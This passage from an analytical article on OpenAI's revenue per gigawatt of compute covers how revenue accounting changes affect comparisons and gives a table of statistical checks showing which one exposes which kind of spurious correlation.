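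The choice of revenue measure seems to matter less for the overall trend. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue nearly tripled from a year earlier, close to the growth in the annualised figures. A change in OpenAI's contracts may matter more for comparisons with 2026. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had counted its 20% share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models as revenue. It stopped receiving this share after a renegotiation in April 2026, so its revenue per GW could fall even if its own business had not changed.

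### Which check exposes which route

A fit that fails a check loses support as a causal claim, but it may still be usable for forecasting while the underlying trends persist. An analyst who extended OpenAI's revenue trend in January 2026 would have been within about 5% in September without knowing anything about capacity, but could not have told OpenAI how much revenue an extra GW would add. In the table, "partly" means the check works only under the stated condition.

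| Check | Imputed data | Shared component | Stable share or ratio | Shared time trend | Measuring scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas on paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, if the scale's formula is public |
| Null simulation | Yes | Yes | Partly, if the ratio can vary in the simulation | Partly, if the simulated trends are realistic | Partly, if the simulation includes the scale |
| Growth rates | No | No | No | Partly, if growth varied | No |
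| Hindcast against time | No | No | No | Partly, if growth varied | No |
| Independent measurement | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly, if it uses a different scale |
| Separated trends | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Another scale | No | No | Partly, if the unit affects the ratio | No | Yes |
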